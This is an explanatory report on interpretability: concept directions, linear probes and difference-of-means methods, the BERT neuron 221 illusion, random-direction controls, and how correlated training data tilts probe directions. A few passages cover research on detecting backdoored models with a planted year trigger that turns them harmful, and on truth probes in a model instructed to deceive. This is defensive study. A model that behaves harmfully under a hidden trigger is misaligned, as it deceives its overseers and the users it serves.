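# Why a direction in a language model can seem to encode one concept when it encodes a mixture

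## What does it mean to say that a direction encodes a concept?

A concept direction is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) use to measure how much of a concept such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or gender is present in a language model's internal state. The method is popular partly because it takes only a few thousand multiplications to turn an internal state that no one can read into a single score. Researchers use these scores to find out what a model has learned, and some hope to use them to detect deception. But a score can sort test examples almost perfectly and still mix the concept with something else, such as the topic of a text or the wording of a prompt.

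### From text to vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A transformer then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in BERT, a small Google model from 2018, and several thousand in larger models.

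A stack of layers then revises the vector. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum. After two layers it is

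h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the attention outputs, and m₁ and m₂ are the perceptron outputs. (The sum leaves out some rescaling steps.) The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. From the last layer's activation the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

This sum is a single vector that has to hold everything the model has computed about a token and its context, including the word's meaning, its grammatical role, the subject of the passage and the tone. A method that extracts one of these therefore always works on a vector that contains the others.

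A text of fifty tokens has fifty activations at each layer, so a researcher must choose among them or combine them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the activation at the last token. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens of the text.

### Neurons, directions and projection scores

In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector. A direction is any vector with the same number of coordinates, so it can combine many neurons. The projection score of a text is the dot product of its activation vector and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

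Suppose a text's activation has only three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 3). Its projection score along the direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. A neuron is a direction with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others, so the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), gives a score of 3. If a second text has the same activation except that its first coordinate is 4, its score along w is 4.8, whether that coordinate is higher because the text is more cheerful or because it is longer.

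Such scores are worth computing if we assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If the hypothesis is true, the projection score approximates how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation strengthens the concept in the model's output.

Whether a language model encodes a concept as a direction depends on the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats the strong version of the hypothesis, that models encode all concepts as directions, as refuted by cases such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that models encode some concepts this way, is nearly impossible to refute because any failure can count as an exception. The survey also describes a model trained on moves in the board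 game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations identified discs as black or white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabeled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming a linear representation needs to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset. Many of the papers they reviewed instead assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

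### Where directions come from

Researchers can start with a direction and look for the concept it encodes. They score a large collection of texts along the direction, read the ten or so with the highest scores, and name the direction after whatever those texts have in common. The name is therefore based on a few extreme cases from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and one of their neurons seemed to mean three different things in three collections of text.

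The other common methods start with the concept. For a difference of means, the researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, then averages the activations of each group. The direction is μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average with the concept and μ₀ is the average without it. For a linear probe, the researcher trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict from the activation whether a text has the concept. The classifier's weights are the direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) lists linear probing among the simplest and most widely used ways to extract a concept.

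The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive texts score 5 and 3 and two negative texts score 4 and 1, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them.

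A probe and a difference of means can give different directions because activations vary even among texts that share a label. The within-class covariance matrix records how widely each coordinate varies within a class and which coordinates vary together. The difference of means doesn't account for this variation, but a probe tends to give less weight to coordinates that vary widely within a class. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula that Sadeghi and Becker use to represent probes in their comparison, does so explicitly by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

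Suppose the two classes lie 2 units apart on each of two independent coordinates, with a within-class variance of 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The difference of means is (2, 2). The Fisher discriminant is (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5), which gives the lower-variance coordinate four times as much weight as the other. If each class is normally distributed, the difference of means has an AUROC of about 0.90 and the Fisher discriminant has one of about 0.94.

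Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference of means and a probe are also different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, whereas a probe is a rule for turning points into scores. If someone rescaled a coordinate to be ten times as large, the displacement along it would grow tenfold, while the probe's weight on it would have to shrink tenfold to leave the scores unchanged. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to use one as though it were the other.

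### Predicting, measuring and using

"This direction encodes sentiment" can mean that the score predicts sentiment, that the score measures sentiment and nothing else, or that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Papers often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence.

Showing that a direction predicts a concept takes the least evidence, a high AUROC on labeled examples that were not used to find the direction. But even a very high AUROC does not single out one direction. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted trigger, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. A difference of means built from unrelated material, such as answering "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, detected the harmful mode with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid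 and colleagues attributed this to the two modes being so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. Such a direction is useful for detecting the harmful mode, but its high AUROC is weak evidence about what it means.

Measurement is a stronger claim, and Klein gives a compact example of why AUROC cannot establish it. Let T be the target concept, say whether a restaurant review praises the service, and let N be a nuisance attribute, a different property that may go along with it, say whether the review praises the food. Each is either 0 or 1. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αN, where α is some number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 the possibilities are:

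| Service (T) | Food (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both score columns, every review that praises the service scores higher than every review that does not, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if we rewrite a review so that only its verdict on the food changes, T does not change, while T + 0.5N changes by 0.5. A direction is confounded if its score changes, as T + 0.5N does, when a nuisance attribute changes and the target does not.

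Correlated test data can hide an even worse mixture, in which food counts for more than service (α > 1). If the two verdicts agree in 90 percent of the reviews in each class, the ranking fails only when a review that praises the service but not the food is compared with one that praises the food but not the service. That happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.99. A score that tracked only the food would reach 0.90 (counting ties as half).

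Testing whether a model uses a direction in its own computation requires an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate one kind, activation patching. They take an activation from the model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it at the same layer into the run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. Without such a test, we can't rule out that a probe is picking up information that later layers ignore.

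In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the direction found by a probe for truth. They instructed the model to deceive and had it judge factual statements as true or false. They analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which here had 16,384. They then ranked these directions twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. Only 12 directions were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing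 random sets flipped 1 percent. The study covers one probe at one layer of one model. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers, but much of what moved the probe's score had little effect on them.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best pushed the model toward it.

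A direction that measures a concept well isn't necessarily one that the model uses, or vice versa. For example, a model that predicts star ratings might well use a direction that blends service and food, even though that direction would be a poor measure of service.

### Two places where bias in the data enters

A direction can encode a mixture of concepts because of the text the model was trained on. If complaints and negations often appear together in that text, training may give them overlapping directions, which a researcher studying the model cannot control. Some evidence suggests that co-occurrence shapes the geometry. Lee and colleagues report a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map could take a model from subject to object for pairs that often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies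 and their chief executives. Whether frequency is the cause remains an open question.

The other is the much smaller set of examples the researcher uses to find the direction. Positive and negative examples often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns, and a difference of means will include all those differences. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that this contamination can occur even when the model represents the target concept linearly.

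Klein used Amazon reviews to separate the two sources. In the natural data, negation appears in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66 and 68 percent). Klein resampled the reviews so that, in separate experiments, each attribute matched the sentiment label in 90 percent of the examples, then trained probes and other linear scores on them. Adding or removing a first-person reference typically shifted the sentiment score by 12 to 17 percent of the gap between the two classes. Adding or removing negation, which is naturally linked to sentiment, shifted it by 5 to 6 percent. With balanced examples, the consistent shift toward the nuisance attribute mostly disappeared, so the problem here came from the examples, and the researcher could fix it. In restaurant reviews, however, changing only the verdict on the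 food still moved some of the most accurate service scores by as much as 28 percent of the gap, even after balancing.

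## Why did one BERT neuron seem to mean three different things?

The neuron was number 221 in the last of BERT's 12 layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues, a group at Google, ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and read the ones that activated this neuron most strongly. The top questions asked what songs such as "Angel" and "Mad World" meant. When the group switched to sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date, such as a report that on 16 June 2006 Everton football club had entered talks about a new stadium. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

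Researchers who each looked at only one of these collections would have come up with neat but different explanations of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. BERT is old, but researchers and automated tools still name directions from their top examples, so it matters how much of the result holds for newer models.

### The experiment

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. Every input to BERT begins with a special marker called the classification token. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the last layer's activation at this token to represent the whole sentence. They used the BERT-base model as released, without fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

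For each direction, the researchers collected the ten highest-scoring sentences in a corpus. Some directions were randomly chosen neurons, and others were chosen at random from all possible directions. As a control, the researchers also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern, meaning a property that several sentences shared, such as a topic, a similar length or a phrase like "coat of arms". The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

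| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns annotators found included military conflict, census data, nested quotation marks and flirtation. A pattern covered more of the ten sentences when those were top-scoring, averaging 6.8 sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. In the random sets where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 5.1 sentences. Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

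That average is less reliable than the other findings. The published neuron counts are 5 from Quora, 8 from the question-answering dataset, 6 from Wikipedia and 6 from novels, for a total of 25. Each item counted therefore seems to be one set of sentences from one corpus, which would mean that annotators saw few neurons in all four. A single set can also contain more than one pattern. Neuron 221 shows that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the corpus, but the study gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

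### Patterns along random directions

The result for random directions matters most because training may have given a neuron a specific function, whereas a random direction is chosen without regard to what the model learned. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, a random direction's cosine with any particular concept direction is typically around 1/√768, or 0.04, so it contains a little of nearly everything the model encodes and not much of any one thing. Yet annotators agreed on a pattern for 27 of the 33 random directions, and they never agreed that a random direction had no pattern.

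This undermines the usual inference from top examples. Ten sentences about songs are evidence that a neuron encodes songs only if such a tidy set would be less likely for a direction that encodes nothing in particular. Here the two rates were 80 and 82 percent, so finding a pattern should leave a researcher about as unsure as before. The samples are small, and the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points, with either one higher. But even if neurons really showed patterns 95 percent of the time and random directions 75 percent, a researcher who was 50 percent confident that a neuron was meaningful should be only 56 percent confident after seeing a pattern.

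The comparison is only about whether a pattern exists. A pattern that fit all ten sentences, or returned in every corpus, could still be informative. The remaining question is why the top ten sentences along an arbitrary direction have anything in common.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, neighboring sentences within a region resemble each other, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

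They checked for separate regions in two ways. First, they used UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep neighbors together. The corpora formed distinct clusters on the map. They also trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, and it easily distinguished most of the corpora. The classifier result deserves more weight because UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

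This fits earlier work on how models group text. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and used an algorithm to sort the averages into five clusters without using the source labels. With BERT-base, 88 percent of the sentences were in a cluster where their own source was the most common. The figure was 70 percent for GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, and 54 percent for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

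The sentences that ended up in another source's cluster show that the model grouped sentences by subject and surface form, both of which usually go along with the source. A subtitle in which a character introduces himself as high priest of the boars was grouped with the Koran, and a line about viruses in a legal text was grouped with the medical documents. More than half of the 597 stray sentences in the software cluster contained numbers.

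The Quora questions can be pictured as a cloud of many clumps, with song questions in one place, math problems in another and career advice in a third. For any arrow drawn through the cloud, one clump lies farthest along it. If that clump is tight, most of the top ten sentences come from it, and they resemble each other because they are neighbors, whatever the arrow stands for. The Wikipedia sentences form other clumps in another region, so the one farthest along the same arrow is about something else. For neuron 221, that Wikipedia clump held sentences that open with dates.

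The farthest clump needs only a small lead to fill most of the top ten. If a corpus had fifty clumps whose positions along the arrow followed a normal distribution, the first would be ahead of the second by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. That is enough when sentences within a clump vary much less than that. This would also explain why a typical pattern covered about seven of the ten sentences. "Songs" would therefore be a bad name for the direction, because a math problem can be halfway along the arrow without being half about songs.

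The researchers tested this account with a locality score. If a direction's top ten sentences come from one clump, they should be about as similar to each other as each is to its nearest neighbors in the full space. If they share only a high score along the direction, they could be far apart in every other respect. For each direction, the researchers computed the dot products between pairs of top sentences, and those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbors. They drew a histogram of each set and divided the area the two histograms share by the area they cover together. For example, histograms with bar heights (2, 6, 2) and (0, 4, 6) share 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 and cover 2 + 6 + 6 = 14, so the score is 0.43. Locality averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one.

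Annotators' imagination played a smaller part. The six annotators varied widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. But without knowing which sets were random, they agreed on a pattern in only 14 percent of the random ones, so imagination can't account for a rate of 80 percent.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Clusters can make a direction appear to mean something when it doesn't, but BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept.

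A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If positivity is global, words like "happy" and "sunny" become more frequent along its direction, whether one starts among novels or encyclopedia articles. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept has no direction. For example, sentences near "E = mc²" may contain many symbols because the model stores mathematical text together, but there is no direction along which text becomes steadily more mathematical.

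Projection scores along a dataset-level direction could have an AUROC close to 1 on held-out examples from one corpus and close to 0.5 on another. A researcher who takes both training and test examples from a single dataset wouldn't notice the drop.

To look for global directions, the group used individual words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted a corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal parts, and counted how often a token appeared in each. If the count rose through all five parts or fell through all five, they called the neuron-token pair monotonic. In Quora, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. They tested the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus against 768 neurons, for a total of 702,720 pairs. Five counts in random order would be monotonic in 2 of 120 possible orderings, or 1.7 percent of the time.

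| Where the pair is monotonic | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| In a given corpus | 23 to 30% |
| In a given two corpora | 7 to 11% |
| In a given three corpora | 3 to 4% |
| In all four | 1.9% |
| In all four, always rising or always falling | 1.6% |

Within one corpus, neurons track word frequencies far more often than expected by chance. But only about 7 percent of the pairs that are monotonic in the novels are monotonic in all four corpora.

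Still, 1.6 percent is much more than coincidence would produce. The share of pairs with a rising count was 13.4 percent in the novels, 11.3 percent in the question-answering dataset, 14.7 percent in Wikipedia and 13.9 percent in Quora. If the corpora were independent, a pair would rise in all four with a probability of 0.134 × 0.113 × 0.147 × 0.139, or about 0.03 percent. Falling in all four is about as likely, so the total would be roughly 0.06 percent, and the observed share is about 25 times that. Of the pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora, more than three quarters move the same way in each, compared with the one in eight expected if rises and falls were independent across corpora. BERT therefore has some directions that mean something similar in all four corpora.

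It's less clear that these directions carry what people usually call concepts. The tokens that were monotonic for the most neurons were the quotation mark (125 neurons), "can" (120), "is" (99), "are" (98) and "was" (97). Among the top twenty, only "god" suggests a topic. The others seem to reflect tense, quoted speech and the difference between questions and statements. Common words also have steadier counts, which makes a consistent trend easier to see. Long sentences contain more of almost every common word, so a neuron that responded only to sentence length could produce many of these pairs. Such a neuron would track a global property of the text, but not one that most researchers are looking for.

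Reading the top ten sentences is also a poor way to find the global directions that do exist. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share one that has nothing to do with the direction. An annotator can also miss concepts that the direction does encode. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a corpus where every sentence expresses just one. The top ten could then contain one sentence for each concept, and the annotator would see no pattern.

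### Weak points in the explanation

The locality scores are the weakest part of the argument. Across all the corpora combined, the difference between directions with and without a pattern is clear (p = 0.0004). Within each corpus, it has the expected sign, but the p-values are 0.009 for Quora, 0.014 for the novels, 0.064 for Wikipedia and 0.090 for the question-answering dataset. With a correction for running four tests, only the Quora result would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

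It is also unclear what the comparison group contains. According to the annotation counts, both annotators found a pattern for every neuron and every random direction they examined in Wikipedia. Yet Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average locality for Wikipedia directions without a pattern. That average must include sets outside the published counts, possibly the random sentences. If so, the test is weaker than it looks, because randomly drawn sentences are bound to be less alike than neighbors.

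The choice of the classification token may also have affected the results. BERT's original training used this token's vector to predict whether one passage followed another. Information about subject and style helps with that task, so the training might have sharpened the clusters. The vector wasn't trained to summarize a single sentence, but the group used it because that was standard practice at the time. Aharoni and Goldberg found similar clusters after averaging over all tokens, so the clustering doesn't depend on this choice, but the annotation results might. The group checked only two earlier layers, 2 and 7, and only informally, but believed the illusion occurred there too.

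Outliers made the patterns in Quora's top examples more repetitive, but they didn't cause the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. The 1 percent of questions that lay farthest from the others, about 1,640 of them, filled 48 percent of all the top-ten places. Many had nested quotation marks, as the song questions for neuron 221 do, so the apparent "songs" pattern may partly reflect punctuation. The group reports that the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 1 percent of questions, and then 10 percent. Rescaling all vectors to the same length also generally left the top sentences unchanged.

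### Evidence from newer models

If narrow corpora cause the illusion, one way to avoid it is to construct an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible and interpret that input instead of examples from a corpus. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues tried this on 924 BERT neurons in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). They adjusted an artificial input vector step by step to increase a neuron's activation, without requiring the vector to correspond to a word. The resulting vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.3, about 3 percent as much.

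The artificial inputs were unreadable. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between unrelated words such as "sofa" and "unit". Real words cover only a small part of the inputs a neuron can respond to, but the rest never occur in BERT's ordinary use, so they may matter little for understanding how the model handles text.

By 2026, researchers could generate readable text for this purpose, which allowed a much better test of top examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) used Qwen3.6-27B, a far larger model than BERT. The researchers started with directions whose intended meanings they knew, one for each of 334 concepts. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. For every direction, they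 took the eight best-matching passages from 10 million tokens of web text and asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to pick the concept from ten candidates.

The judge identified the right concept for 61 percent of the directions in a current model when it read top passages from a corpus. Guessing would give 10 percent, and texts written about the concept gave 99 percent. Top passages are therefore informative but often misleading. The judge was right for 96 percent of the directions when it read text that a specially trained model had generated to match each direction.

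The failures of the corpus search have two possible explanations. The web sample may contain little text that strongly expresses the concept, so the top matches are about something else and fit the direction only incidentally. Or the direction itself may encode a mixture, because 48 examples can easily differ in more than the concept, and the top passages could then reflect a real part of that mixture. The high score for generated text favors the first explanation for most of these directions.

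Generated text has its own weakness because the examples are too similar. In a separate test on directions from a sparse autoencoder, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a model write descriptions based on either kind of example. Descriptions based on generated text matched 38 percent of the passages that activated a direction, compared with 71 percent for those based on corpus passages.

Even in a good corpus, the examples that activate a direction most strongly leave out much of its behavior. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes directions that respond strongly to one kind of text and more weakly to others. The top examples nearly always come from the dominant kind, so a description based on them omits the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top examples are correlational evidence, which shows what accompanies a high activation but not what causes it.

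Researchers have also repeated the comparison with random directions, mostly on sparse autoencoders. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a reading direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a writing direction, which the autoencoder adds back to rebuild the activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some on Google's Gemma-2-2B while keeping every writing direction close to a random starting point. A language model described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

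This result resembles the BERT one, but the directions were less random than "close to random" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting point, which allows a learned part up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that all the parts the experimenters didn't freeze were still trained, including the reading directions. In another variant, which is closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did, the reading directions were random and stayed fixed, and only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. Random directions in a modern model can therefore yield convincing descriptions, but less reliably than trained ones when the descriptions have to predict new examples, which is a harder test than spotting a pattern in ten sentences.

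In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the larger models, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those from the trained originals. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. Much of what makes a feature easy to describe must therefore come from regularities in the text. However, features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers.

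Later work offers some hope that the illusion in BERT came partly from the choice of neurons as the unit of study. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares random neurons with random sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts, while the features were more specific and easier to interpret. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images. But doing better than neurons is not a demanding test if neurons do no better than random directions.

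*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes a narrower argument about neurons that promote one particular next word. These neurons may not produce the illusion because they promote the same word in any context, and their top examples came from at least two parts of a large mixed corpus. Two parts is a modest check, though, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

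*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a dataset-level concept from a global one. For each of three question-answering datasets, the researchers trained a probe to detect false answers using as few as possible of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B's perceptron modules. The probes selected 10 neurons for general trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for questions from web searches. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and web lists shared one, and no neuron was on all three.

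By that measure, the neurons look specific to their datasets. Yet every probe performed better than chance on both of the other datasets, so some of the signal was shared. The lists differ partly because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 selections, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected, and which of these neurons a sparse probe selects is almost arbitrary. Even when Cavus and colleagues only resampled the examples within one dataset, two lists shared on average just 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared on either.

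## How do correlated examples tilt a concept direction?

When researchers build a direction from labeled texts, correlations in those texts can tilt it toward an attribute they didn't mean to capture. For example, if most reviews that praise a restaurant's service also praise its food, a direction meant to capture praise for service will usually respond to both. How far it tilts toward food depends partly on the strength of the correlation and partly on the method, because a difference of means and a trained probe can go wrong on different data.

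### The difference of means

Suppose that an activation x is the sum of a target part, a nuisance part and random noise:

x = Tu + Nv + noise

The target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1. The target moves the activation by u and the nuisance moves it by v. u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, so the language model represents the two attributes along separate directions. Half of the examples have T = 1. The training correlation ρ is the fraction of each class in which N matches T, so N is 1 in a fraction ρ of the examples with the target and 1 − ρ of those without it.

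The noise averages out over many examples, which leaves these class averages:

μ₁ = u + ρv

μ₀ = (1 − ρ)v

The difference of means is therefore

μ₁ − μ₀ = u + (2ρ − 1)v

The weight on the nuisance is 2ρ − 1, which is 0 at ρ = 0.5, 0.4 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. This weight is also the nuisance sensitivity, because changing only N changes the score by that amount, while changing only T changes it by 1. At ρ = 0.9, rewriting a review's verdict on the food shifts the "service" score 80 percent as far as rewriting its verdict on the service does. Collecting more examples with the same correlation doesn't reduce the tilt.

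The problem is worse when the nuisance has a large effect on the activations. If it moves them b times as far as the target does, the difference of means is u + b(2ρ − 1)v and the nuisance sensitivity is b²(2ρ − 1). The b is squared because it scales both the nuisance part of the direction and the change in the activation when the nuisance is edited. With b = 2, even ρ = 0.7 gives a sensitivity of 1.6, so the score depends more on the nuisance than on the target.

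In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave language models short logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). To find a direction for correct reasoning, they subtracted the average activation on failed problems from the average on solved ones. But success correlated almost perfectly with giving one of the two labels, so the direction mostly encoded the label. When they added this direction to the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent because the model started calling valid conclusions contradictions.

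### Why a tilted direction can be more accurate

The Fisher discriminant divides the difference of means by the within-class variance. In the equation above, T is constant within a class, so the only variance along u is that of the noise, σ². Along v there is also the variance of N, which is ρ(1 − ρ). The weight on the nuisance, relative to the target, is then

(2ρ − 1) × σ² / (σ² + ρ(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.73 when σ² = 1, 0.42 when σ² = 0.1, and 0.08 when σ² = 0.01. The noisier the target, the more weight goes to the nuisance. Klein simulated the same equation with 256 coordinates and a lot of noise, and found a nuisance sensitivity of about 0.75 at ρ = 0.9 with every standard method, including trained probes.

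In noisy data, this weight improves predictions. If a review's service verdict is hard to read from its activation, and the food and service verdicts match in nine out of ten reviews, the food verdict is useful evidence about the service. The table compares three directions built with ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1.

| Direction | Nuisance sensitivity | AUROC, test data with ρ = 0.9 | AUROC, balanced test data |
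|---|---|---|---|
| Target only (u) | 0 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.42 | 0.994 | 0.961 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.889 |

On test data with the same correlation as the training data, the clean direction has the lowest AUROC. Choosing the direction with the highest AUROC would select one with a nuisance sensitivity of 0.42, and the one with a sensitivity of 0.80 would score about as well as the clean one. Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and so have the same correlation.

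### Tilt without an overall correlation

Balanced examples may not be enough for a trained probe, even though both formulas give a weight of zero at ρ = 0.5.

Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a linear classifier can often separate a few hundred examples without error. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found this for all 148 concepts they tested in an image model, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. Many directions then fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the researcher gets. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, logistic regression tends toward the max-margin direction, which separates the two groups with the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

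We can represent each of four reviews as a pair of numbers, (concept feature, nuisance feature). The concept feature is how strongly the review praises the service, with negative numbers for criticism. The nuisance feature is 1 if the review praises the food and −1 if it criticizes it.

| Review | Coordinates | Distance from boundary, concept only | Distance, both features equally |
|---|---|---|---|
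| Mild praise for the service | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Strong praise for the service | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Mild criticism of the service | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Strong criticism of the service | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

Half of the reviews in each class praise the food, so food praise and class are uncorrelated overall. The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the difference of means, (4, 0), has no food component.

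The concept feature alone separates the classes with a margin of 1, but weighing both features equally gives a margin of 1.41. No classifier can do better, because the boundary has to pass between the two mild reviews, which are only 2.83 apart. The max-margin direction therefore gives food as much weight as service. Its nuisance sensitivity is 0.5, because changing the food verdict changes the sum of the two features by 2, and the class averages of that sum are 4 apart. If the mildly positive reviewer had disliked the food, the review would be at (1, −1), exactly on the boundary.

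The max-margin direction tilts because it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Here those would be the mild reviews, in which the two verdicts agree. The strong reviews, in which the verdicts disagree, are far enough away that the boundary can move closer to them without reducing the margin.

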